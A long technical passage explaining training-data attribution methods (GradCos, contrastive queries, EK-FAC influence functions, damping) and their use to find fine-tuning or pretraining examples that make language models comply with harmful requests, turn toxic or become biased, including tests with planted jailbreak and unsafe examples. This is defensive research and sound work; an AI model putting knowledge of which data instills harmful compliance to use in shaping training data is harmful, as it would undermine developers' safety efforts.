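The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 while the model favours the rejected answer relative to the reference model, and close to 0 once it strongly favours the preferred one. At $m = 3$ it is about 0.05. A pair that the model has already learned therefore has a very small gradient, and its dot product with any query is small. GradCos divides this factor out, so a pair that would barely change the model can rank as high as one that would change it a lot.

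A contrastive query is still needed when the training examples are themselves contrastive. Suppose both answers in a pair are harmless but annotators preferred the one with a list, and the pair's gradient in the two-parameter model is (5, 0). Its cosine is 0.8 with the harmful answer (4, 3) but zero with the contrastive query (0, 4). A mislabelled pair, which prefers the harmful list (4, 3) to the acceptable one (4, −1), has a cosine of 1 with the contrastive query. If the pair were labelled correctly, the cosine would be −1.

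A query can have the same form as the DPO loss. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this form, without $\beta$ or a reference model, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find the sentences from which small language models learn grammar. They paired grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they built a query from up to 462 pairs and used EK-FAC to rank about 2.4 million training sentences against it.

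They set aside the sentences that directly showed the construction in question, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy on held-out pairs fell more than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra fall was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3. If the query had mostly reflected general fluency, removing the sentences it ranked highest would have lowered accuracy on all 15 phenomena about equally, so the ranking found sentences specific to each phenomenon. The controls were random removal, keyword search and the direct examples, so it is less clear how much worse a query made from the grammatical sentences alone would have done.

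### A test on properties with a known source

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared rankings with and without contrast in an experiment where they knew which training sentences carried the property they were looking for. It has three steps:

1. *Isolate.* Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filter every sentence that contains it out of the training corpus.
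2. *Verify.* Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Keep only the test pairs that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, since the full model presumably learned those from the filtered-out sentences.
3. *Recover.* Score the training sentences against both members of each pair, subtract the scores, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

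Sindlinger and colleagues put the correct sentence in the role of the unwanted answer, because they wanted to find the training examples that taught the model the correct sentence. Their scores are cosines, so they subtracted scores rather than gradients. They used small GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of five million sentences for each grammatical phenomenon.

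They chose four phenomena: quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"). In the table, GradSim is GradCos on compressed gradients. TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, also correct for curvature. The results shown are for the largest training corpus.

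| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Test pairs kept | GradSim: top ten with the property | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98%, 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Question word order | 59%, 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Words that need a negation | 86%, 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Reflexives | 75%, 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Contrast helped more for some phenomena than others. For quantifiers and question word order, K-FAC did almost as well with the correct sentence alone. For reflexives and words that need a negation, contrasting the two sentences found substantially more of the right sentences than using either one alone. This may be because "There are few cars" contains an unusual construction that dominates its gradient, while "The boy hurt himself" is an ordinary sentence in which only the last word matters.

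The low figure for reflexives understates how many relevant sentences were found, because many of those counted as errors were also relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" gives indirect evidence of how the pronoun has to match the subject, and Dai and colleagues' retraining shows that such evidence can matter a great deal. BM25's score of 100% reflects how the test was built. Sindlinger and colleagues had filtered out reflexives by matching word forms, and a keyword search that contrasts "himself" with "herself" will almost always find sentences containing "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the whole group of sentences but not without just the top-ranked ones, so they can't say which of the supposed errors influenced the model.

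Facts were harder to trace. For facts like "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connected (here, Warsaw and Poland), and contrast made little difference. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and most of them were also in that 66%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to cosine similarity, which divides by the gradient's length and so gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

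The models are small, each setting had one training run, and the negation result depends on 33 test pairs. The filters also made mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the filter for question word order by hand and found that only 62% of the sentences it caught had the construction, so the 50% in the table is approximate.

### When the contrast measures something else

Subtraction removes only what the two answers have in common. Suppose the acceptable answer in the two-parameter example is a one-sentence refusal in prose, with gradient (−1, −1). The contrastive query is then (5, 4), and A, B and C get cosines of 0.78, 0.97 and 0.62, almost the same as without contrast. This seems a realistic worry, because Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of the same question answered in two different formats had almost nothing in common.

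Two outputs that differ by only one word can still differ in token length. The tokeniser in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. This was one of their reasons for dropping a set of test pairs that contrasted the two words. "Himself" is also two tokens, while the other reflexives are one. When they scored sentences by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability, the number of reflexive pairs that passed the verification step fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's precision on them rose from 30% to 46%.

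An LLM judge can cause a similar problem if it tends to score long or polite answers higher. The weights will then depend partly on length and politeness, and training examples that are curt but harmless will look like causes of misalignment.

Some behaviours have no obvious acceptable counterpart. A model asked what it would do as ruler of the world could give many acceptable answers, and subtracting only one of them also subtracts that answer's quirks from the query. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the incorrect sentence alone was a weaker guide than the correct one, and they give the same explanation, that it is just one of many possible wrong forms. Averaging over several acceptable answers should help, as should comparing whole sets of harmful and safe examples. Judge-weighted sampling does this automatically, but only if the model produces both kinds of answer. If all ten answers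 to a question get the same score, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing.

Sometimes the format of the training examples is part of the cause. The lists and maths questions that He and colleagues selected made a model much more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a query that contrasts a harmful list with a harmless list could give those examples a score near zero. To find them, the query would have to contrast the harmful answer with what the model would otherwise have said, which is usually a refusal. But a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer and formatted differently, so the query would again match examples that share only the harmful answer's format.

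## EK-FAC: influence functions with an approximate curvature matrix

Subtracting an acceptable answer works only if that answer matches the harmful one in everything but the harm. Influence functions can reduce the weight of shared features without such an answer, because they account for the rest of the training data. If thousands of other examples already determine how often a model writes lists, adding or removing one list hardly changes that, so containing a list adds little to an example's influence score.

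### Deriving the score

The average loss over all $N$ training examples is $J(\theta)$. We assume for now that training has reached the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $J$. We can then derive the influence of an example $z$ on a query $q$ in four steps.

1. Give $z$ slightly more weight, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. The minimum moves from $\theta^*$ to a nearby point $\theta(\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes it.
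2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$.
3. Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The result is $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_z = 0$, so $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Its entry for a pair of parameters is the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other increases.
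4. By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$.

Flipping the sign, so that a positive score again means that $z$ promotes the unwanted output, gives

$$\text{Influence}(z,q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

Removing $z$ should raise the loss on the harmful output by about $1/N$ times this score. The calculation behind GradCos covered one training step on $z$ alone, whereas this score estimates the effect of refitting the model to all the other examples without $z$.

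The inverse Hessian accounts for that response. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters away from the minimum, and the loss on the other examples pushes them back. These pushes balance after a tiny movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, but only after a much larger one in flat directions. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides each component of the push from $z$ by the curvature in its direction.

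Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter example is 16 on the format axis and 1 on the harm axis. Dividing the query gradient (4, 3) by these numbers gives (0.25, 3). The plain dot products were 32 for the benign list A, 4.8 for the harmful list B and 6 for C, which is harmful in another format. With the divided gradient they become 2, 2.55 and 6, so the benign example falls from first to last.

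This works because the curvature happens to be high in the direction that the developer doesn't care about. But in the career-advice data, every answer bears on whether the model gives bad advice, so the curvature may well be high in the bad-advice direction too. The correction would then shrink the part of the gradient that matters.

### Why nobody computes the exact inverse

A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its block of the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Storing these at four bytes each would take over a petabyte, and a language model has many such layers.

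LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used in 2017, computes $H^{-1}g_q$ without forming $H$. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, and the same series works for suitably scaled matrices. LiSSA adds up this series term by term. Each term needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes at least as much compute as a gradient. But the series often needs thousands of terms to become accurate, and LiSSA has to start again for each new query.

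### The EK-FAC algorithm

EK-FAC replaces the curvature matrix with an approximation that takes little compute to invert. Martens and Grosse introduced its predecessor, K-FAC, in 2015, and George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) recounts that both were methods for training networks and were later used for influence functions. The algorithm has seven steps.

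1. *Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.* The loss curves partly because it is a curved function of the model's outputs, and partly because the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps only the first part. What it discards is negligible if the model predicts every training example almost perfectly. In return, $G$ never has negative curvature. For language models it equals the Fisher information matrix, which one can estimate by sampling next tokens from the model's own predictions on training texts, computing the gradients, and averaging the products of their entries.
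2. *Treat each layer separately.* Set every entry that links weights in different layers to zero. This assumes that the sampled gradients of different layers are uncorrelated. It discards the fact that two layers may affect the output in similar ways.
3. *Factor each layer's block.* A layer's gradient for one token is its input $x$ times its error signal $e$. K-FAC averages these separately, into $\Sigma_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ and $\Sigma_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$, and approximates the block by their Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The layer above now needs 34 million numbers. The assumption is that inputs and error signals are independent, so any tendency of certain inputs to come with large errors is lost.
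4. *Diagonalise both factors.* This finds the eigenvectors of each factor, the directions that it only stretches, and the eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching. Pairing each input direction with each output direction gives 16.8 million directions in the space of the layer's weights. This step loses nothing.
5. *Re-estimate the eigenvalues.* K-FAC takes the curvature along each paired direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC measures it, as the average squared gradient along that direction. It keeps K-FAC's directions, though, so if the true directions of curvature are not such pairs, that error remains.
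6. *Add damping.* Add a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that no division is by a number close to zero.
7. *Apply the inverse.* Express the query gradient in the new directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert back. The score of a training example is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient.

A layer with a single weight shows why step five helps. Suppose its input is 1 and its error signal is 2 on half the tokens, and both are 0 on the rest. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 0.5, by the average squared error signal, 2, and estimates a curvature of 1. EK-FAC averages the squared gradient itself, which is 4 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, and gets the correct value of 2.

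Step five also helps with long texts. The gradient for a passage is the sum of the products for its $T$ tokens. The average squared gradient grows with $T$ if these products are independent, but with $T^2$ if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected grammatical features to behave more like the independent case and features such as the passage's topic more like the identical case. They therefore fitted the two factors as if tokens were independent, but used the gradient of the whole passage to re-estimate the eigenvalues.

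In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much the approximations reduce accuracy, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting to see how well the scores predicted the results. The predictions were less accurate with K-FAC than with the exact Hessian. The table shows how much each step between the two contributed to that drop for a network eight layers deep, after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes over the data.

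| Approximation | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Layers treated separately | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factored blocks, corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The correction in step five is worthwhile because K-FAC, which omits it, is substantially less accurate. The Gauss-Newton step caused most of the error early in training, when the network still fitted its data badly. Language models never predict every next token almost perfectly, so the first column may be more relevant to them than the last. However, a small digit classifier is weak evidence about transformers.

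Spending more compute on EK-FAC doesn't remove these errors, because they come from the assumed form of the matrix. LiSSA does approach the right answer, but slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it with LiSSA's series, using EK-FAC to rescale each step. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations and predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC in almost all of the paper's tests, including one on a fine-tuned GPT-2. The biggest gain was on a convolutional image network, where the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.25 to 0.6, although averaging over several trained models also contributed to the higher figure.

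### How damping changes the ranking

The damping term $\lambda$ can change which examples rank highest. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example, the average curvature is 8.5, so $\lambda$ would be 0.85.

| Training example | No damping | $\lambda = 0.85$ | $\lambda = 16$ | Plain dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
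| A: long, benign list | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 32 |
| B: short, harmful list | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.22 | 4.8 |
| C: harmful, in another format | 6.00 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 6 |

Even the modest value puts the benign list back above B, and at $\lambda = 16$ the order is the same as for the plain dot product. Adding $\lambda$ barely changes the large eigenvalues but can greatly increase the small ones in proportion to their size. When $\lambda$ is much larger than all of the eigenvalues, dividing each component by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$ shrinks them all by nearly the same factor, so the curvature has almost no effect on the ranking.

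Damping suppresses low-curvature directions, which carry much of the useful signal. Wang and colleagues computed influence scores for two small image classifiers using only the directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff. The scores predicted the effects of retraining less accurately as more low-curvature directions were removed. They also showed that stopping LiSSA's series early has nearly the same effect as extra damping, which may be one reason influence functions computed with LiSSA did badly in some earlier comparisons.

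### What the score means when training stops early

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum, but language model training does not. Developers stop well before a minimum, and a network with billions of parameters has many settings that fit the data equally well. As a result, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues or no inverse.

In 2022, Bae and colleagues separated the error of influence functions into five sources and found that most of it came from these mismatches between theory and practice. They argued that the damped formula estimates something else, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The function gives the parameters that minimise

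$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta) \;+\; \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its output at $\theta_s$. For a language model, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a negative $\varepsilon$, the formula describes making the finished model fit $z$ slightly worse while penalising any change in its parameters or in its outputs on the training data.

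At $\varepsilon = 0$ the minimum is at $\theta_s$ by construction, even if training had not finished, so the four-step derivation holds. The curvature there is exactly $G + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping therefore introduces no error for this target, and the only errors come from treating layers separately and factoring the blocks.

A high score therefore predicts that the harmful answer would become less likely if a developer could make the finished model slightly unlearn this piece of career advice while keeping its other outputs fixed. This adjustment is close to the further training that Wei and colleagues proposed as a gold standard for people who have only the final model. The score does not measure how training might have gone differently without the example from the start. Grosse and colleagues expected the method to miss such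 effects, for instance when a network forms a new internal circuit or reorganises its representations, and scores often mispredict the effect of retraining.

### From 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They studied four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. Many of their queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned AI assistant larger than all four models. The results are therefore about where the pretrained models could have acquired such responses.

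"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked the EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function. The paper minimised this function's objective accurately for small networks trained on tables and images, and approximated the minimum with many optimisation steps for five queries on the 810-million-parameter model. In every test, EK-FAC correlated better with this target than the plain dot product did, and about as well as LiSSA. It was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. The passages ranked highest by the dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those ranked highest by EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

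This is good evidence that the approximation computes what it is meant to, at least up to 810 million parameters. It isn't evidence about GradCos, because the dot products were not normalised, and Hanawa and colleagues had found that normalising improves them greatly.

Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts:

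- *Filtering by keywords.* They ranked passages with a version of the BM25 search formula and computed gradients for only the top 10,000. This is fast, but it hides any passage that affects the query without using its vocabulary.
- *Batching queries.* They compressed each query's gradient, after applying the inverse curvature, into matrices of rank 32, which changed the scores very little. Hundreds of compressed queries fit in memory at once, so each training gradient could serve all of them. They searched at least ten million unfiltered passages this way.

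The most influential passages changed with the size of the model. For a joke answer in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and Nickelback is the official government band, the smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the answer, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's were political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. For a maths problem about a girl selling clips, the smallest model's top passages included a legal dispute over clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. In the smallest model, English passages that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean or Turkish translation, but this cross-language influence grew with model size. The pattern was weaker for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

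If this holds for unwanted behaviour, keyword filtering will miss more of the training examples that cause it as models grow. But the apparent sophistication had limits, since a passage mattered only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. With the order reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero. Grosse and colleagues also excluded from their main examples any passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They couldn't tell whether those scores were errors.

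Influence was also spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the distributions plotted for eight queries to the largest model, no single passage would raise the log-probability of the answer by as much as 1 (an increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7). Deleting a handful of passages from a pretraining corpus is therefore unlikely to remove a behaviour of this kind.

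### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

An unwanted behaviour in a fine-tuned model may come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. Scoring pretraining passages by their gradients in the fine-tuned model doesn't work if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, and it ignores how pretraining affected fine-tuning. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an influence function that accounts for both stages.

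They treat fine-tuning as if it had included a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_p\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta_p$. With $\theta_f$ for the fine-tuned parameters, and $H_p$ and $H_f$ for the Hessians of the two stages, the score is

$$\text{Influence}(z,q) = g_q(\theta_f)^\top\, (H_f + \alpha I)^{-1}\, H_p^{-1}\, g_z(\theta_p).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the effect of giving a pretraining passage extra weight, which shifts the pretrained parameters in proportion to $H_p^{-1}g_z$. Fine-tuning then starts from these slightly shifted parameters. The second inverse keeps most of the shift in directions where the fine-tuning loss has low curvature and shrinks it in other directions. Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both matrices.

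Real fine-tuning has no such penalty. To support assuming one, Bao and colleagues report that in two pairs of public models, fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than 8% of their overall length. This shows that the weights stayed close to their starting values, but not that they ended up where the penalty would have put them.

Before testing the two-stage formula, they compared ways of computing the ordinary one on a small language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. For each of ten queries, they ranked 500 training examples with each method and compared the order with that from conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver used as the reference. A rank correlation of 1 in the table means the orders are identical. Arnoldi approximates the Hessian by its dominant eigenvectors, and TRAK uses several models trained on random subsets of the data.

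| Method | Rank correlation with reference | One-off preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | reference | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Plain dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi | 0.07 | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, perceptron layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |

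On these figures, EK-FAC takes less computation than conjugate gradient from the fifth query onwards. The correlation of 0.61 is still well below 1, even for a tiny model. It measures how accurately each method solves the influence formula, without any retraining. TRAK estimates the effect of the data in a different way, so its result is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

Bao and colleagues tested the two-stage score on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model whose pretraining data contained most of the facts in the test. The task was to find sentences that state the answer to a question, such as where someone was born. None of the methods came close to doing this reliably, but with light damping ($10^{-6}$ or less), the two-stage score did better than the one-stage score, the plain dot product and keyword search. At $10^{-4}$, the gaps between the gradient methods were small, which is consistent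 with the two-parameter example.

Bao and colleagues also applied it to a three-billion-parameter assistant that had wrongly said fortune cookies come from China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article says that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that Kyoto had a very similar one in the 19th century. The article is relevant, but it contradicts the answer that its high score suggests it promoted. Its relevance is also less surprising because they had first narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the query.

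### Cost, software and the link to GradCos

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight. This takes $M/P + P/M + 1$ numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with four times as many inputs as outputs, or the reverse. For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each factor into two diagonal blocks and ignoring the entries outside them.

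LoRA shrinks the EK-FAC factors less than it shrinks the gradients. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a pair of added rank-32 matrices has 64 times fewer weights than the layer itself. But the pair's EK-FAC factors are only about a third smaller than the layer's, because they still include two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of eigenvectors.

Kronfluence, an open-source library for K-FAC and EK-FAC, divides the work into a fitting step and a scoring step. Fitting takes a lot of compute, but the library saves the result so later queries can reuse it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) warns that the scores depend on the data used for fitting. If a model's training data are not public, the user has to choose a substitute, and that choice also affects the ranking.

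The Bergson library also implements EK-FAC. Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model Bergson, kronfluence and dattri could each handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. With EK-FAC, Bergson and kronfluence both reached 14 billion parameters, and dattri reached 0.77 billion. With plain dot products, Bergson reached 72 billion, kronfluence 32 billion and dattri 1.5 billion.

Bergson's documentation lists GradCos as an influence function in which the identity matrix replaces the Hessian and every gradient is scaled to length 1. The identity matrix treats all directions as equally curved, so the influence reduces to a dot product, which the scaling turns into a cosine. EK-FAC corrects for curvature but not for gradient length. If the benign list A were three times as long, with gradient (24, 0), its undamped influence would be 6, the same as C's.

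One can apply both corrections by dividing the undamped scores of the original examples by the lengths of their gradients. This gives 0.25 for A, 2.55 for B and 3 for C, which separates the harmful examples from the benign one more clearly than either correction alone. It is less certain that the curvature is worth computing on real data, because the measured gap between EK-FAC and GradCos in work on emergent misalignment is small.

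## Detecting harmful examples that were planted or labelled

Detection tests with planted examples can help show whether curvature or any other refinement is worth computing. *DATE-LM* compares most of the methods described so far on a test of this kind, its toxicity task. Each training set has 10,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat and fewer than 100 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench. The queries are other unsafe examples from these three collections. A random ranking would get an AUPRC of about 0.01.

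A harder version of the task adds safe examples that look like the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the average AUPRC over the collections without and with these look-alikes.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of activations (no gradients) | 0.672, 0.498 | 0.759, 0.597 | 0.989, 0.585 |
| Plain dot product of gradients | 0.522, 0.326 | 0.550, 0.302 | 0.371, 0.234 |
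| GradCos | 0.584, 0.466 | 0.686, 0.510 | 0.567, 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704, 0.515 | 0.695, 0.481 | 0.627, 0.372 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571, 0.313 | 0.609, 0.334 | not run |

All of these scores are far above chance, but a gradient method beat a simple comparison of activations only once, when LESS did so by a small margin on Pythia 1B. Ready-made moderation classifiers had widely varying scores. Without look-alikes, every gradient method beat OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored 0.269, but none reached Llama Guard's 0.782 or WildGuard's 0.827.

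EK-FAC did worse than GradCos in all four comparisons. The curvature correction may not be the cause, because EK-FAC scores also depend on the length of each training gradient, which GradCos divides out. The plain dot product has the same weakness as EK-FAC, and EK-FAC did somewhat better than it without look-alikes and about the same with them. Dividing by gradient length seems to matter more on this task than correcting for curvature.

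The look-alikes barely affected the best classifiers. WildGuard fell only to 0.817, while every attribution method did much worse than before, including the comparison of activations. *DATE-LM* found that these methods ranked many of the safe examples near the top, and attributes this to their sensitivity to style. A refusal of a harmful request contains the same request as the query and much of the same vocabulary. None of the methods compared used a contrastive query, so an obvious thing to try would be subtracting the gradient of a refusal from that of a harmful answer. Mistaking refusals for harmful examples is also worse than an ordinary false positive, because a developer who deletes them is removing the examples that teach the model to behave safely.

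### Harmful answers made mostly of ordinary text

*DATE-LM* based this task on an experiment by Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. By their counts, they hid 97 unsafe examples in a dataset of about 41,800 (0.23%). Their method, DABUF, attributes a model's harmful outputs to its fine-tuning data. They tested it on jailbreak data, in which a model complies with harmful requests it should refuse, and on gender-biased data.

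DABUF beat the best existing detectors' AUPRC by up to 7.5 percentage points on jailbreaks and by up to 44.1 points on gender bias. The gap on gender bias is probably due as much to the detectors' limits as to DABUF's strengths, because moderation classifiers learn a fixed list of harms and a biased remark may not fit any of them. WildGuard did better than DABUF on XSTest-Response, though that dataset comes from the paper that introduced WildGuard. Pan and colleagues also retrained models on the data that DABUF had filtered and found them safer.

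Long answers made detection harder, because most of a jailbroken answer is ordinary text. Suppose each ordinary token adds 1 to an answer's gradient along one axis, and each harmful token adds 1 along a perpendicular axis. A 200-token answer with 20 harmful tokens then has gradient (180, 20), and its cosine similarity with a purely harmful example is only 0.11. For a ten-token answer with five harmful tokens, it is 0.71. The gradients of real ordinary tokens point in many directions and partly cancel, so they should lower the similarity less than in this example, but they still lower it.

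For jailbreaks, DABUF therefore uses a moderation classifier to pick out a small set of clearly unsafe training examples, then searches for others that resemble them. These examples serve as the query instead of the model's outputs. Outputs that show gender bias are simpler, so DABUF uses them directly as the query.

This is a sensible way to extend a classifier's reach, since the classifier needs to find only a few bad examples and attribution can search for the rest. But a classifier can't supply the first examples of a harm it doesn't recognise, so this brings back some of the dependence on a fixed list of harms that Pan and colleagues set out to avoid. A high score also now means that an example would push the model in the same direction as a known bad example, which doesn't directly explain why the model gave a particular answer.

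A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), distinguishes the tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, and reduces the noise from the neutral tokens in both the query and the training examples. The paper reports large improvements for attribution on both tasks, and better results than methods based mostly on moderation classifiers.

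### Scoring tokens instead of documents

Dilution is worse in pretraining data, where a document can contain a single insult among thousands of tokens. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to look for the documents that made it toxic. They first tried the model's own toxic outputs as queries, but these were too rare and too alike. Instead, they averaged the gradients of many toxic passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts and continuations, using the Detoxify classifier to decide which continuations were toxic.

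The standard influence scores worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the training examples, starting with the highest-ranked, and retraining from scratch reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the examples reduced it by 33%, but also made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The training set did contain toxic examples to find, since removing those that Detoxify itself rated as toxic cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 56.0% to 30.4%.

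Coalson and colleagues found that the high-scoring documents often contained common harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". They made two changes to the score. They subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic passages from that of toxic ones, which makes the query contrastive, and they scored each token separately. With $g_{z,j}$ for the gradient of the loss on token $j$ of document $z$, the score of that token is

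$$S_j = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} g_{z,j},$$

where EK-FAC again supplies an approximation of $H^{-1}$. Adding up the scores of all the tokens gives the influence score of the whole document, so scoring tokens separately adds no new information about the total. It does stop a long harmless passage from hiding a short toxic one. If an insult scores 6 and the rest of the document scores −5, the document scores only 1, but the insult still stands out.

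Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens didn't work well in preliminary tests, so they used a more elaborate selection:

1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1% as potentially toxic.
2. Rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. This favours documents with several marked tokens over those with one isolated spike, which Grosse and colleagues had found were often irrelevant.
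3. Go down the list of documents, selecting each marked token and its immediate neighbours.
4. Stop after selecting 2% of all the tokens in the training data.

They then trained on all the documents but reversed the sign of the loss for the selected tokens, so training made those tokens less probable. The results below are for Pythia 1B, with scores from the same model. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

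| Training or defence | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing examples with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Removing examples rated toxic by Detoxify | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO after ordinary training | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Steering the output with a reward model | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Toxicity dropped a lot, but fluency clearly fell too. When Coalson and colleagues applied the same penalty to already trained models during further training, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8 and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, which looks like a much better trade-off.

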